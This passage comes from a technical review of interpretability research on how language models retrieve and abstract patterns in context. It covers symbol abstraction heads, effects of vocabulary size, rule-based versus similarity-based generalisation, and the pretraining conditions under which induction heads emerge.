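Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied a task that requires more than matching. Each prompt has two examples of a pattern, such as "fork lamp fork" and "tree coin tree", then an incomplete one, such as "ship bell". The answer is "ship" if the examples follow ABA, and "bell" if they follow ABB. Llama3-70B was right 95% of the time when the tokens were chosen at random.

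They traced the answer through three groups of heads:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads register whether the last token of each example repeats the first or the second. Their output mostly represents that role, A or B, whichever token fills it.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict which role comes next.
3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token in the incomplete example that has this role.

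When the researchers removed heads from any one group, starting with those that had the largest effect, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In a control test, they had to remove almost all the heads to get the same result. They selected the heads using only 20 prompts that the model had answered correctly, but tested the removals on different prompts.

The middle group has little in common with ordinary induction heads. Across all heads, the middle group's score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the induction score, but 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues calculated the function-vector score on the same two patterns, so the second correlation may be higher than it would be on other tasks. Still, the result fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that literal matching and learning a task from examples depend on different heads.

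The model's representations aren't fully abstract either, because the outputs of the first two groups still contain some information about the particular tokens. This might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained much smaller models from scratch on a similar task with one example. These models also developed symbol abstraction heads, but not the other two groups. Instead, they kept the two query tokens in separate parts of the last position's vector, and later layers moved one of them into the part that determines the output, depending on the pattern. So a small model and a large one may complete the task differently even when they behave alike.

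They also tested how vocabulary size affects what a model learns. They changed the internal code for the example's last role from A to B, or the reverse, using an average over many prompts. If the model relies on a code that is the same for all tokens, its answer should switch. With two patterns and 100 tokens, the models generalised to new sequences, but only 5% of answers switched. With 500 tokens or more, nearly all did. When models were trained on ten patterns with 100 tokens, 95% switched.

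Li and Webb also gave each token a fixed role in training and reversed the roles afterwards. Models with 100 tokens failed, much as T5 did when researchers switched its letter sets, but models with larger vocabularies still followed the pattern, even though every token's role in training was now misleading. A large vocabulary doesn't always help, though. Anand and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 10,000 but never learned to use the context when all their words had fixed roles.

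### Weights can hold rules, and context can hold examples

Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, found that small transformers tended to apply rules when generalising from information in their weights, and to rely on similarity to specific examples when generalising from information in context.

Suppose a red circle and a red square are both labelled "fep", a blue square is labelled "gam", and a model has to label a blue circle. Colour alone explains all three examples, so the simplest rule gives "gam". But a model that compares whole objects has no clear answer, because the blue circle has the same shape as the red circle and the same colour as the blue square.

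The researchers tested this with pairs of random vectors in place of shapes and colours. Small models always followed the rule when they had learned the examples in training. When the examples were in the context, the models chose each label about equally often, as they would if they were comparing whole objects. Training on sequences that required the rule changed this result, but adding layers, heads or classes did not.

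Chan and colleagues tested a 70-billion-parameter language model with words for colours and shapes, and it partly followed the rule from context. Because the model generally preferred colour, they compared its results with a control in which colour and shape predicted the label equally well. A 7-billion-parameter model followed the rule less, and a 1-billion-parameter model hardly at all. Chan and colleagues suggest that natural language contains many simple rules and that larger models are better at learning them. The small and large models differ in both size and training data, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

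A small model that answers from context hasn't necessarily inferred the simplest rule, and one that answers from its weights may have done more than memorise cases. For anchor tasks, though, comparing whole objects can be enough to answer correctly, because the query's closest match is its own earlier copy.

Some tasks need both the weights and the context. In the prompt "Louvre, France; Big Ben, Britain; Sagrada Família", the examples show that the answer should be a country, but the model must have learned in training which country the Sagrada Família is in. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) built an artificial version of this task with 256 subjects and eight kinds of fact. In pretraining, a long string of filler tokens before each fact indicated its kind.

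A two-layer transformer learned the facts but scored close to zero when it had to infer the kind of fact from example pairs. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on such pairs for half of the subjects, after which it also did well on the other half. The model had already learned the facts about those subjects, so it only had to learn a new way to use them. Similarly, a model that has a good embedding for a familiar token may need little more training to use it as a new anchor, even if it fails at first.

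### When retrieval appears in pretraining

Induction heads form early in pretraining. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that the number of training tokens needed is roughly

N ≈ 574,000 × B^0.63 × C^0.38,

where B is the number of sequences in each training step and C is the number of tokens per sequence. Doubling the number of sequences therefore makes the heads form after about 23% fewer steps but 55% more tokens. Predictions from the formula correlated very closely with the results (r = 0.986). The number of parameters, which ranged from 50 million to 7 billion, made no significant difference.

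Whether the heads form depends on how many tokens repeat an earlier token and how often the same token follows as before. Aoyama and colleagues varied both. According to their fitted boundary, for strong heads to form, the same token has to follow about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens are repeats, and about 89% of the time if only 1% are. In reading comprehension the same token always follows, which gives a much more reliable signal than ordinary text.

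In experiments on artificial data, no strong induction heads appeared when each token was otherwise independent of the one before, even when repetition was very frequent and reliable. Dependence between consecutive tokens can't be a general requirement, because Gonon and colleagues' models formed such heads on sequences of independent random vectors.

Behaviour changes at a similarly early stage. In *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024) tested whether models could repeat nouns from earlier in a text. Models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters gained this ability suddenly after about 1% of the training tokens, though the two smallest gained it slightly later. In the Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around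 step 16,000.

Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads and later lost much of that behaviour, but no heads made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that induction is a step towards the more complex function-vector mechanism, but they didn't test whether function-vector heads would still develop without it. The strongest induction heads kept their scores or declined slightly, and none showed the complete loss that Singh and colleagues saw in the character task. Induction probably persists because ordinary text keeps introducing new names and phrases that a model can predict only from the context.

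### Natural text has no clean held-out anchors

In natural text, almost any token can recur with the same continuation, so ordinary pretraining uses nearly the whole vocabulary as anchors. Most new words are new combinations of familiar tokens. The exceptions are rare or unused tokens, like those in Gemma 3, which may have poor embeddings. Feucht and colleagues avoided such tokens by drawing their random sequences from shuffled real documents, so their nonsense-copying test covers new combinations of tokens but not new anchors.

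With a large vocabulary, it also matters less whether a model has a general matching rule or a list of anchors. The 50-million-parameter model in the study by Aoyama and colleagues has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 768-dimensional vectors. By the earlier calculation with random vectors, a head that stored a match for every token but one would score the missing token at about 65 and the others at about 66.

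The meanings of tokens also affect a pretrained model's predictions. After "blue", a model may be more likely to predict "sky" regardless of where the two words appear in a list. Bajaj and colleagues shuffled their lists thousands of times to average out such preferences, but an average can hide that a model retrieves well after some words and badly after others. Armeni and colleagues found that when retrieval first appeared, all their models were better at repeating concrete nouns than abstract ones. In the two smallest models, this advantage lasted until the end of training. Reporting accuracy separately for each anchor word would show how much retrieval depends on the word.
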